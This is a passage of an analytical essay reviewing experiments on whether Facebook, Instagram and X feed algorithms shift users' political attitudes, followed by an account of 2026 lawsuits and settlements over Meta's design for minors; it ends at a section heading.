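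The same project has since produced another null result. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes an experiment that removed posts for half of its nearly 16,000 users if they came from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70% over three months, and none of ten measured outcomes changed on either platform. The intervention was small for most people, removing about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. It was potentially much larger for the most exposed 2.5% of users, who got roughly 60% of their political and social content from pages and groups through such sources. They showed no change either, though the estimates for them are less precise. Removing political advertisements also had no detectable effect in Allcott and colleagues' experiment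 during the same election.

### How much a null result rules out

The 2023 results showed that the effect on affective polarisation was smaller than about 0.03 s.d., according to the economist Cunningham (2023), who complained that almost everyone discussed them as if they showed no effect. The chronological-feed study could reliably detect differences of 0.032 s.d. or more. Whether an effect of this size counts as small depends on how fast attitudes change anyway. By Cunningham's figures, affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 s.d. over 40 years, or 0.0275 s.d. a year.

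The surveys took place while the altered feeds were still running, after about a month and a half on average. If Facebook's feed had been causing all of the national growth at a steady rate, avoiding it for that long would make a difference of 0.0034 s.d., roughly a ninth of what the study could detect. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting a difference that small would take about two million people, 87 times the 23,000 in the experiment. An experiment of that size is therefore unsuited to detecting a change as slow as the one Lanier describes.

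It is well suited to detecting faster changes. If the feed added 0.03 s.d. every month and a half and none of the effect faded, the total would be 0.24 s.d. a year, almost nine times the national trend. The results make a change that large very unlikely for the average user.

Most participants had also used Facebook for years before the experiment. Turning down a possible cause of hostility does not immediately remove the hostility it has already produced. If an effect fades with a half-life of h months, the share of it that disappears t months after the cause stops is

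1 − 2^(−t/h)

If years of Facebook use had raised people's hostility towards the other party by 0.3 s.d., and the new feed removed the cause completely, the drop in hostility after a month and a half would depend on the effect's half-life. With a half-life of one month, 65% of the effect would be gone, a drop of 0.19 s.d. that these studies would almost certainly detect. With a half-life of two years, only 4% would be gone, and the drop of 0.013 s.d. would probably be too small to detect. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against large effects that wear off quickly, but weak evidence against large effects that last.

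Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure effects that accumulate over years, but they found no sign that people who had joined Facebook more recently responded differently. They also note that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and that increasing it might polarise people more than reducing it depolarises them.

Each experiment was also limited because it changed only the participants' feeds. A participant with a chronological feed still talks to colleagues whose feeds are ranked. If politicians have learned to write angrier posts because ranking gives angry posts more reach, she also sees that anger on television. Both groups are exposed to these influences, so comparing the groups cannot reveal their effects.

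Cunningham tried to allow for such gaps, one of which is that the experiments cut people's exposure to political content on Facebook by only about 15%. Cunningham's rough guess is that social media's effect on the whole country could be 10 or 20 times larger than the experiments would measure, which would make the results compatible with social media having caused all the growth in polarisation. On these round numbers that goes a little too far, since 20 × 0.03 is 0.6 s.d., or about half the growth.

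Cunningham doubts, for reasons unrelated to the experiments, that social media is the main cause of polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries show no consistent trend. These facts are strong evidence against blaming feeds for most of American polarisation, but they don't rule out a modest contribution in recent years.

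### Emergency changes during the study

After the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook, meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The chronological-feed paper did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the control group had therefore not been using Facebook's normal algorithm.

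Guess's team found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day to the following March. They conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the difference between the feeds that Guess's team found.

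A rough calculation suggests that the algorithmic feed would keep some of its advantage. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set to 100, the algorithmic feed's share is 59.1. Undoing the 24% cut from the emergency changes raises that to 59.1/0.76, or about 78, which is still 22% below the chronological feed. This assumes that the emergency changes affected only the algorithmic feed and applied for the whole experiment. The two studies also define untrustworthy sources differently, so this is an estimate of the problem's likely scale, not a corrected result.

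The criticism is less serious for the findings on attitudes. The altered feeds had been running for about 40 days by the election, and the first post-election survey began the next day. If the main changes to the algorithm came after the vote, early respondents had formed their answers mostly under the older ranking. Outsiders can't be sure of that, because Meta has not published the exact timing of most of the changes. Later answers are more open to the objection, because a comparison with a cleaned-up algorithm might miss harm that the ordinary one does.

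Courthouse News reports that *Science*, which had published the study, printed the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial and a reply from the original team. Guess and his co-authors had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. An editor at the journal said no correction was warranted but people would be citing the paper in the coming election, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing.

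The dispute is relevant to how far to trust research that a company makes possible. Meta funded the chronological-feed study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, according to UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works. But the study had substantial safeguards. Under the same rules as the advertising experiment, Meta could not block a result it disliked. The academics took no money from Meta and registered their analysis plans before seeing the data. Meta could turn down a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

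These rules protect against a company hiding unfavourable results, but they do not give the academics control over the platform. Meta's own classifiers decided which sources were like-minded or untrustworthy, and its engineers could change the ranking during the experiment. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called this "independence by permission" and warned against using it as a model for future work, as UTS recounts. There is no sign that anyone rigged the results, but a company that can alter its algorithm while others study it could make the algorithm look better than usual. For that reason, Bagchi and colleagues want the law to require disclosure of major changes.

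### Paying people to leave

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of staying off a platform entirely. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform, and offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 for staying off for the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five.

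On a typical day during those five weeks, the paid group was about 83% less likely to use the platform. Facebook users spent some of the saved time on other apps, including about eight extra minutes a day on social media other than Facebook and Instagram. They did not replace the lost political news elsewhere, and reported getting slightly less of it overall.

Even leaving Facebook completely hardly changed people's political attitudes. It reduced affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, roughly one year of the national trend, but this did not pass the researchers' threshold for significance. They could rule out effects on issue positions larger than 0.04 standard deviations, and they detected no change in turnout. People who left may have become less likely to vote for Trump, by a margin equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Biden, but that result also fell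 just short of the threshold.

Behaviour and knowledge changed more. Political participation fell by 0.167 s.d. among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 s.d. among those who left Instagram, mainly because they signed fewer online petitions and posted less about politics. Less posting is expected when people leave a platform they could post on. Leaving Facebook also lowered knowledge of recent news by 0.098 s.d., but it may have made people slightly better at telling true claims then in circulation from false ones, such as the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast.

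An earlier experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists found a stronger effect. In a study of 2,897 users, they paid people to leave Facebook for about a month before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving reduced the study's index of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations, and many writers have cited this as proof that Facebook polarises people.

Cunningham examined the questions in the index and found that the biggest contribution came from one about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook naturally changes what news people see, and few researchers would call that polarisation. Without this question, the effect is half as large and no longer statistically significant. The 2018 data also show no significant effect on feelings towards the other party, although Allcott and colleagues report a significant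 fall of 0.10 s.d. in polarisation over issues.

They suggest that 2020 may have differed because a presidential election fills every other channel with politics too, or because the surveys asked about different issues. The 2020 study deserves more weight because it is several times larger, but both results fit reasonably well with a reduction in polarisation of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

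People who accept $150 to leave Facebook may differ from those who would refuse. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main analysis. Leaving Facebook removes friends' news, group discussions and advertisements as well as the algorithmic ranking, so even a large effect would not have shown that the algorithm caused it.

The clearest lasting change was in how much time people spent on the platforms. In the nearly two months after the payments stopped, people who had left Facebook for six weeks still spent 23% less time on it than the control group, and those who had left Instagram spent 15% less. They also trusted political information from the platform a little less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that time away may have made them more aware of how much poor or inaccurate content they had been seeing.

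## Experiments on X that changed what users saw

Facebook's 2020 experiments took an algorithmic feed away from people who had used it for years, so they could not show what the algorithm does to someone who starts using it. Researchers could test this on X in 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed, labelled "For you", and a chronological one, labelled "Following", by paying people who had chosen the chronological feed to switch. Other teams have used browser extensions to reorder X's posts, which lets them test particular kinds of content without the company's help.

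### Switching the algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users in July 2023 through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic feed, which is the default, or its chronological one, and offered $2.50 for staying on it and answering a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers analysed these two groups separately so they could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

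| Percentage at the end of the study | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Share of policy priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
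| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and the share of Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, people became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of conservatism to about the 55th. Views on the war in Ukraine, which are part of the index, moved towards the Kremlin's position.

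Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change detectably. In a summary for the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues are easier to change than political identities, which may take much longer to shift.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which agrees with the null results on Meta's platforms. The index moved an estimated 0.02 s.d. in the conservative direction, and the margin of error rules out a leftward move of more than about 0.03 s.d. Too few participants is therefore unlikely to be the reason that switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect of switching it on, especially as the switch-off group was three times the size of the other.

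Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people only at the beginning and the end, so the shift may have built up over seven weeks or happened in the first few days. But it probably does not keep growing at the same rate. An extra 0.12 s.d. every seven weeks would add up to about 0.9 s.d. in a year, and habitual users of the algorithm would be far more conservative than people who had just switched to it. In the table, these two groups gave nearly the same answers. They differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits an effect that levels off, as in the repetition experiments, better than one that keeps growing.

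### How followed accounts could preserve the change

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. Users then follow some of those accounts, and keep seeing their posts after switching to a chronological feed.

To see what the algorithm promotes, the researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, and several hundred did. Posts in the algorithmic feeds averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological ones. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feeds and 21.5% in the chronological ones. For news organisations, the shares were 11.3% and 26.7%.

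The algorithm shifted the feed's political balance much less than it reduced news. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the feed to 17.1%, and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The average participant still saw nearly two liberal posts for every conservative one, but the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm also promoted liberal activists about as much as conservative ones, in percentage points.

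Among users who started with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on made them more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 s.d., but had no significant effect on whether they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching it off made no significant difference to the kinds of account people followed, so they mostly kept the accounts they had.

Following one new account can noticeably change a chronological feed. Suppose someone follows 200 accounts that each post once a day, then adds an activist who posts 30 times a day. The activist then writes 30 of the 230 daily posts, or 13%. If the activist posts mostly in the evening and the user reads the feed only then, the share is higher.

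The researchers tested this part of the explanation by recording what each participant's chronological feed would contain at the end of the study, whichever feed they had been using. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed before the experiment, which makes it more likely that the algorithm caused the difference.

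The estimate is probably too high, however, or the follow data are incomplete. The algorithm raised the share of people following any conservative account by only 3.7 points. Even if all these extra people saw only conservative posts, the average share would rise by less than four points. Some of the remaining increase could come from people who already followed one conservative account and added more, or from accounts that the researchers' software failed to classify as conservative. The recordings also came from a small group, and the margin of error runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

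The algorithmic feed is X's default, so many people in the chronological group had presumably used it before. If first exposure has a lasting effect, it is unclear why their opinions had not already shifted. They may have left the algorithmic feed quickly, or used an older version that promoted different accounts. Or the effect may fade after a year or two, as people stop following accounts that annoy them. The experiment did not switch the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people, which would be the most direct test of how long their opinions stay changed.

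### How strong the evidence is

The key comparison included 1,206 people, with follow data for 556 of them. In groups of about 280, a difference of 3.7 percentage points in following conservative accounts is roughly ten people. The p-values for the single items about Trump and Republican priorities were 0.022 and 0.023. If the algorithm had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about once in 45 tries.

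With many questions, a study will produce some results like that by luck. The main summary covers six outcomes, including use of X and two measures of the accounts people followed. The simplest correction for six tests requires a p-value below about 0.008. None of the six meets that threshold, though the Zelensky question is close at 0.009. That correction is rather strict when the answers are related. The index avoids the problem by combining all the questions about policy and current events, and its p-value is 0.004. So there is likely some effect, but the margin of error runs from 0.04 to 0.21 s.d., which means the effect could be only a third of the headline figure.

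Because the researchers randomised within each starting group, self-selection cannot explain why people who switched the algorithm on became more conservative than those who did not. It could explain why switching on and switching off had different effects. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. The difference in effects remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead people both to choose the chronological feed and to respond differently to new content.

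The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unmoved, although the sample is too small to test this reliably. The result therefore looks more like pushing people further in a direction they already liked than converting them.

Participants knew that the study concerned X's feed and which feed they were using, but not what the researchers expected to find. Nobody asked them whether they thought their opinions had changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a slight change, but it doesn't show whether participants could notice it.

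### Engagement scoring or the owner's choices

The experiment cannot show whether Elon Musk had tilted the algorithm, because it measured what the feed promoted without access to the reasons. Readers may suspect that he had, since he had owned the platform for more than six months when the experiment began and endorsed Trump about a year later.

There is fairly good evidence that some of the tilt predates Musk's ownership. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Twitter staff and academics, covering about 2 million users, in which the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. The experiment found no such amplification for extreme groups. Musk's company could have strengthened the tilt after he took over, but comparing the two studies cannot settle whether it did, because they measured different things.

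In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says the change in attitudes may be a by-product of competition for attention. The algorithm promotes whatever people engage with, and in the United States in 2023 that happened to be more conservative. On this view, the same algorithm could favour the left in another country.

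*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this could happen. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 US users and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts, such as tradition, security or caring for others. The accounts people followed tended to express values like their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that clashed with the user's values, with a correlation of −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans.

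Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they often reply in order to argue. X's 2023 algorithm gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. A Democrat who argues with conservative posts may therefore be causing the algorithm to show them more of those posts. This might also help explain why Democrats' opinions hardly changed in the 2023 experiment, since people who reply in anger are unlikely to be persuaded.

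The evidence for this loop is suggestive but limited. The labelled engagement records cover 961 actions by 149 users, and only a small minority of those actions were replies. The researchers say an experiment is still needed to test whether replying causes the mismatch. Outsiders also cannot run the most useful test of Musk's influence, which would compare how X ranks liberal and conservative posts with equal predicted engagement. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, something other than engagement would be raising their rank.

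For now, the political shift seems most likely to have been a side effect of X's effort to increase engagement, which succeeded. Nothing in the published scoring rewards a user for becoming more conservative. However, X's 2026 algorithm predicts whether a user will follow an account. If the version running in 2023 also rewarded follows, X was encouraging the action that seems to make the political shift last.

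These experiments cover only X, whose political users are unusual. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* that TikTok also treated the parties differently. They trained automated accounts on Democratic or Republican videos and collected more than 280,000 recommendations, but did not measure how the recommendations affected attitudes.

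### Engagement compared with what users say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a feed that shows people angry posts is giving them what they want. Over about two weeks in February 2023, the researchers collected tweets for 806 Twitter users: the first ten that each person's algorithmic feed would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants rated these tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. They said what emotions a tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

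The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 s.d., and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 s.d. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17 s.d. These standard deviations are of ratings within the chronological feed, so the figures are not comparable with the 0.12 s.d. change in opinions above. The worse feelings a tweet causes may also fade within hours.

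Participants liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so people were spending time on a feed whose political content they would not have chosen.

This supports Lanier's account of how feeds darken people's mood better than Facebook's word counts did, because participants reported how they felt. The support is only partial, though, because readers of the algorithm's tweets felt happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the tweets to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions.

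Milli and colleagues also built a feed from what people said they wanted. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and selected the ten highest. The selected tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship, mainly because the selection removed tweets from the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much as before towards the other. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those produced by the engagement feed.

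Ranking tweets by what people say they want may make their time on X more pleasant without making them any fairer to their opponents. As a possible remedy, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. A platform could choose from thousands of tweets instead of 20, so it might find civil posts from opponents that this small pool lacked.

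The study took a snapshot of feeds, so it could not track changes in users. Milli and colleagues also note that the algorithm still influences their chronological comparison, because users may have found some of the accounts they follow through it. Gauthier and colleagues later proposed the same mechanism. Because of it, the comparison may understate the algorithm's total effect on what people see.

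### A week with more or fewer hostile posts

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed the amount of hostility in people's feeds and measured the effect. It ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, whose feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. Participants used X in a web browser with an extension that sent each batch of posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked them for eight signs of hostility, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisanship. A political post counted as hostile if it showed at least four signs. About a tenth of the posts in the average feed met this definition.

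In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a random half, and their exposure to those posts fell by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that suited the user's own politics, about 11 a day on average, and exposure rose by 23%. All participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees, before the experiment and the day after it ended.

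People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the national trend in hostility, but that is mostly because the trend is slow. The margins of error are wide, from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming, so the true effect could be very small. The evidence is stronger because the two experiments produced opposite results of similar size, as one would expect if hostile posts cause hostility.

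Brief surveys inside the feed also recorded emotions. Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 when the extension pushed hostile posts down, and rose by about 5 when it added them. The survey the day after found no detectable effect on emotions, but the difference in feelings about the other party remained. The experiment did not test whether that difference lasted longer than a day.

This is one of the few studies with evidence on whether people noticed. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% said it had not, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the team, told Northeastern University that users "can't notice anything" about the re-ranking. However, the researchers did not ask whether people thought their view of the other party had changed.

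Even so, the experiment comes close to what Lanier describes. Researchers who controlled a feed set out to change attitudes and succeeded slightly, and most of the people affected did not notice how it was done. In Fogg's terms this was persuasion, because the researchers intended the change. A company or government that controlled a feed could presumably do the same with worse aims. But the experiment shows only what somebody could do with a feed, and X's own algorithm can show people hostile posts without being designed to change their attitudes.

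Showing users hostile posts also seems to have done little to increase engagement. Neither experiment significantly changed time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A larger study might have found small differences.

### Several months with gentler feeds

A week of re-ranking moved people by two degrees, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested what several months would do. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. Three of its five alternative algorithms came from a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two. One algorithm promoted constructive posts, using software that detects qualities such as compassion and reasoning. A second did the same and also demoted insults and outrage.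 A third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, and a fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the five algorithms lowered hostility between the parties by 0.027 s.d. On the thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. All five estimates were reductions, but only two were significant on their own. Promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage lowered hostility by 0.042 s.d., and adding news lowered it by 0.044 s.d.

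The researchers compare the 1.5-degree effect with a national trend of 0.6 degrees a year, so it equals two and a half years of change. By Cunningham's figure of 0.0275 s.d. a year, the 0.027 s.d. effect equals only about one year of change. The index also includes how comfortable people would be with friends from each party, which may have changed less than the thermometer ratings. Either way, the effect is about as small as such a study can detect.

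If slight changes had kept accumulating at two degrees a week, hostility would have fallen by about 30 degrees over 15 weeks. The long trial found a change no larger than the short one did. The comparison is imperfect, because the algorithms were different, the short study selected people who saw a good deal of politics, and the long trial's extension did not work on phones, where most people do most of their scrolling. But Stray and colleagues also think the effect had probably levelled off, since industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months.

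The attitude data cover a shorter period than the trial. The algorithms started between early September and early October and the last survey was in mid-January, so people had used them for roughly three to four months. Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who had installed the extension answered that survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it should not have created a false effect, but people who stay in a study for months may not respond as others would. The trial had ten main outcomes, and there was no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence.

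Like Facebook's experiments, the trial could not show what would happen if a whole platform changed its algorithm. Stray and colleagues expect the effect would then be larger, because prolific posters would write more constructively and users, being less hostile, would share less hostile posts. That is plausible, but people who write for a living have long found ways around ranking rules.

Participants spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Apparently X's own ranking was not keeping users on the platform as long as it could, and the feed could be made gentler without reducing the time they spent there. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the algorithms that added news and posts that defied stereotypes. The researchers do not know why, but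 they suggest that bad news is unpleasant to read, and that these algorithms may have replaced posts people valued with ones from accounts they had never chosen to follow.

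## Court cases and European rules on addictive and manipulative design

Researchers can measure how a feed affects people, but they seldom see what its designers intended. Courts can compel companies to hand over internal documents and executives to testify, and European regulators can demand data and risk reports. In 2026 these powers produced a good deal of evidence about design goals. Almost all of it concerns compulsive use, which people struggle to control, and most of it concerns children. Juries and judges did not have to decide whether feeds change what users believe or like.

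### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., after finding Meta and YouTube liable for harm she suffered as a minor. Calvert notes in *A Landmark Tech Ruling and What Lies Ahead* (2026) that no jury had penalised social media companies in this way before. K.G.M. had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and she blamed the design of both for her compulsive use, depression and anxiety.

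Her lawyers had to get round Section 230, a 1996 US law under which a website is generally not liable for what its users post, so they sued over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendation algorithms instead of any particular post. The trial judge let the case go ahead because it concerned "product design and other non-speech issues", according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), which strongly criticises the verdict.

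The jury found both companies negligent, which means they failed to take reasonable care. This finding does not establish intent, because a company can be negligent without wanting to addict anybody. But half of the money was punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, as well as an intention to injure them. The award therefore required more than carelessness, but not a finding that either company set out to create addicts. This is roughly how the law handles a case that fits Fogg's requirement of intent poorly, in which a company knows what its product does to people, may even dislike it, and carries on.

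Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a difficult family life, and YouTube argued that it is more like a streaming service than a social network. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed. The sum is trivial for them, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

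### Harm as pollution in New Mexico

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The jurors decided that Meta knew it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden its knowledge of the sexual exploitation of children on its apps, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). Much of the case was about predators and had little to do with how a feed orders posts. State investigators had set up a profile for a fictitious 13-year-old girl, and the attorney general said sexual content and solicitations soon flooded it.

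Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled on the state's other claim, that Meta had created a public nuisance. His order of 6 August requires Meta to put $567 million into a programme for young people's mental health (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). Biedscheid likened the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. This comparison treats the harm as a side effect, whereas Lanier thinks the change in users is the platforms' product.

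The order limits under-18s in New Mexico to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. It also requires warnings and restricts AI chatbots. The attorney general had also asked for changes to the recommendation systems, but Biedscheid declined to order them because they might conflict with Section 230 and the right to free speech, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). Teenagers may therefore see less of the feed, but Meta can still select posts for it in the same way. Meta has said it will appeal.

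### A trial that ended in a settlement

In the largest case, 29 states sued Meta in federal court in 2023. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 but never reached a verdict. The states claimed that Meta deceived the public about the risks of its platforms, used unfair features that "induce compulsive use" in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). The states' lawyer accused Meta of a long effort to hook children for profit, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens*.

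Meta settled with 51 attorneys general on 26 August, the day after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, began testifying. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, quote Virginia's attorney general as saying that Meta "intentionally deceived the public" about addictive features. This is one side's claim, and because of the settlement, no jury ruled on it. Meta said the agreement builds on its existing work to support parents and teenagers. It had a strong reason to settle whether or not the claim was true, since the four states in the first trial wanted roughly $200 billion.

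| Case | Legal basis | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligence | $6 million | Verdict stands; both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico v. Meta, jury stage | Consumer protection law | $375 million | Verdict in March |
| New Mexico v. Meta, judge's stage | Public nuisance | $567 million and safety measures | Meta has said it will appeal |
| States v. Meta, Oakland | Deception, unfair practices, children's privacy | $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion and design changes | Settled; judge has approved it |

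The range in the last row comes from PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Meta will pay the upper figure only if Google and TikTok accept similar terms. Even then, the payments would average $1.7 billion a year over ten years, or 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Texas reached a separate agreement, which brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

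Most of the design changes limit how long and how easily teenagers can use the apps. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift, and a ban on showing teenagers like counts. Teenagers can also choose a feed without personalisation, which IAPP's *A view from DC* calls "the boring feed option".

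The ordinary feed remains the default, and Meta has to remind teenagers of the alternative only four times a year. In *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute doubts that many will switch. Internal Meta data from the litigation show that fewer than 2% of users adopted some of its safety tools. The institute adds that a similar option in Europe has not measurably improved young people's satisfaction or well-being. This may be because few people use it, since moving people to a chronological feed did cut their use of Facebook in the 2020 experiment.

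The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, makes a similar complaint in *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine*, describing design that captures and holds attention as "the business model working as intended". The evidence from these cases supports that claim fairly well, but the claim is about attention, which Lanier rejected as too simple an answer to what the companies sell.

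### Engagement targets in internal documents

According to EPIC, a US privacy group, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which showed that the company understood the risks its designs posed to minors. Such documents are good evidence of what a company knew, but showing what it wanted requires other evidence, such as its targets.

The Los Angeles jury saw some of these targets. In emails from 2014 and 2015, Mark Zuckerberg set goals of increasing the time people spent on the company's apps, in one case by 12%. A 2022 document listed "milestones" for Instagram, with average daily use rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg had told Congress in 2024 that he did not give his teams goals for time spent. He told the jury that the company used to have such goals but had dropped them to concentrate on usefulness, and that the milestones helped senior managers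 check the company's performance.

YouTube has been more open about its target. In 2012 it set out to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and it succeeded.

The Instagram milestones amount to an increase in daily use of two minutes each year, or ten seconds each month. A user whose habit grew at that rate would probably not notice. So if these milestones were goals in practice, they are the closest thing in the trial to a plan for "gradual, slight, imperceptible" change. However, they concern only behaviour, and average use can rise because an app has become more compulsive, because it has become better, or because its lightest users have left. A target for minutes is also not evidence that the company wanted to change people's politics or tastes, though pursuing it may change those too.

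The documents may also be unrepresentative. The plaintiffs' lawyers searched a vast number of messages for the most damaging ones, and one employee's remark may not reflect company policy. This objection applies less to Zuckerberg's emails because he controls the company.

### California's "mirror" ruling and free speech

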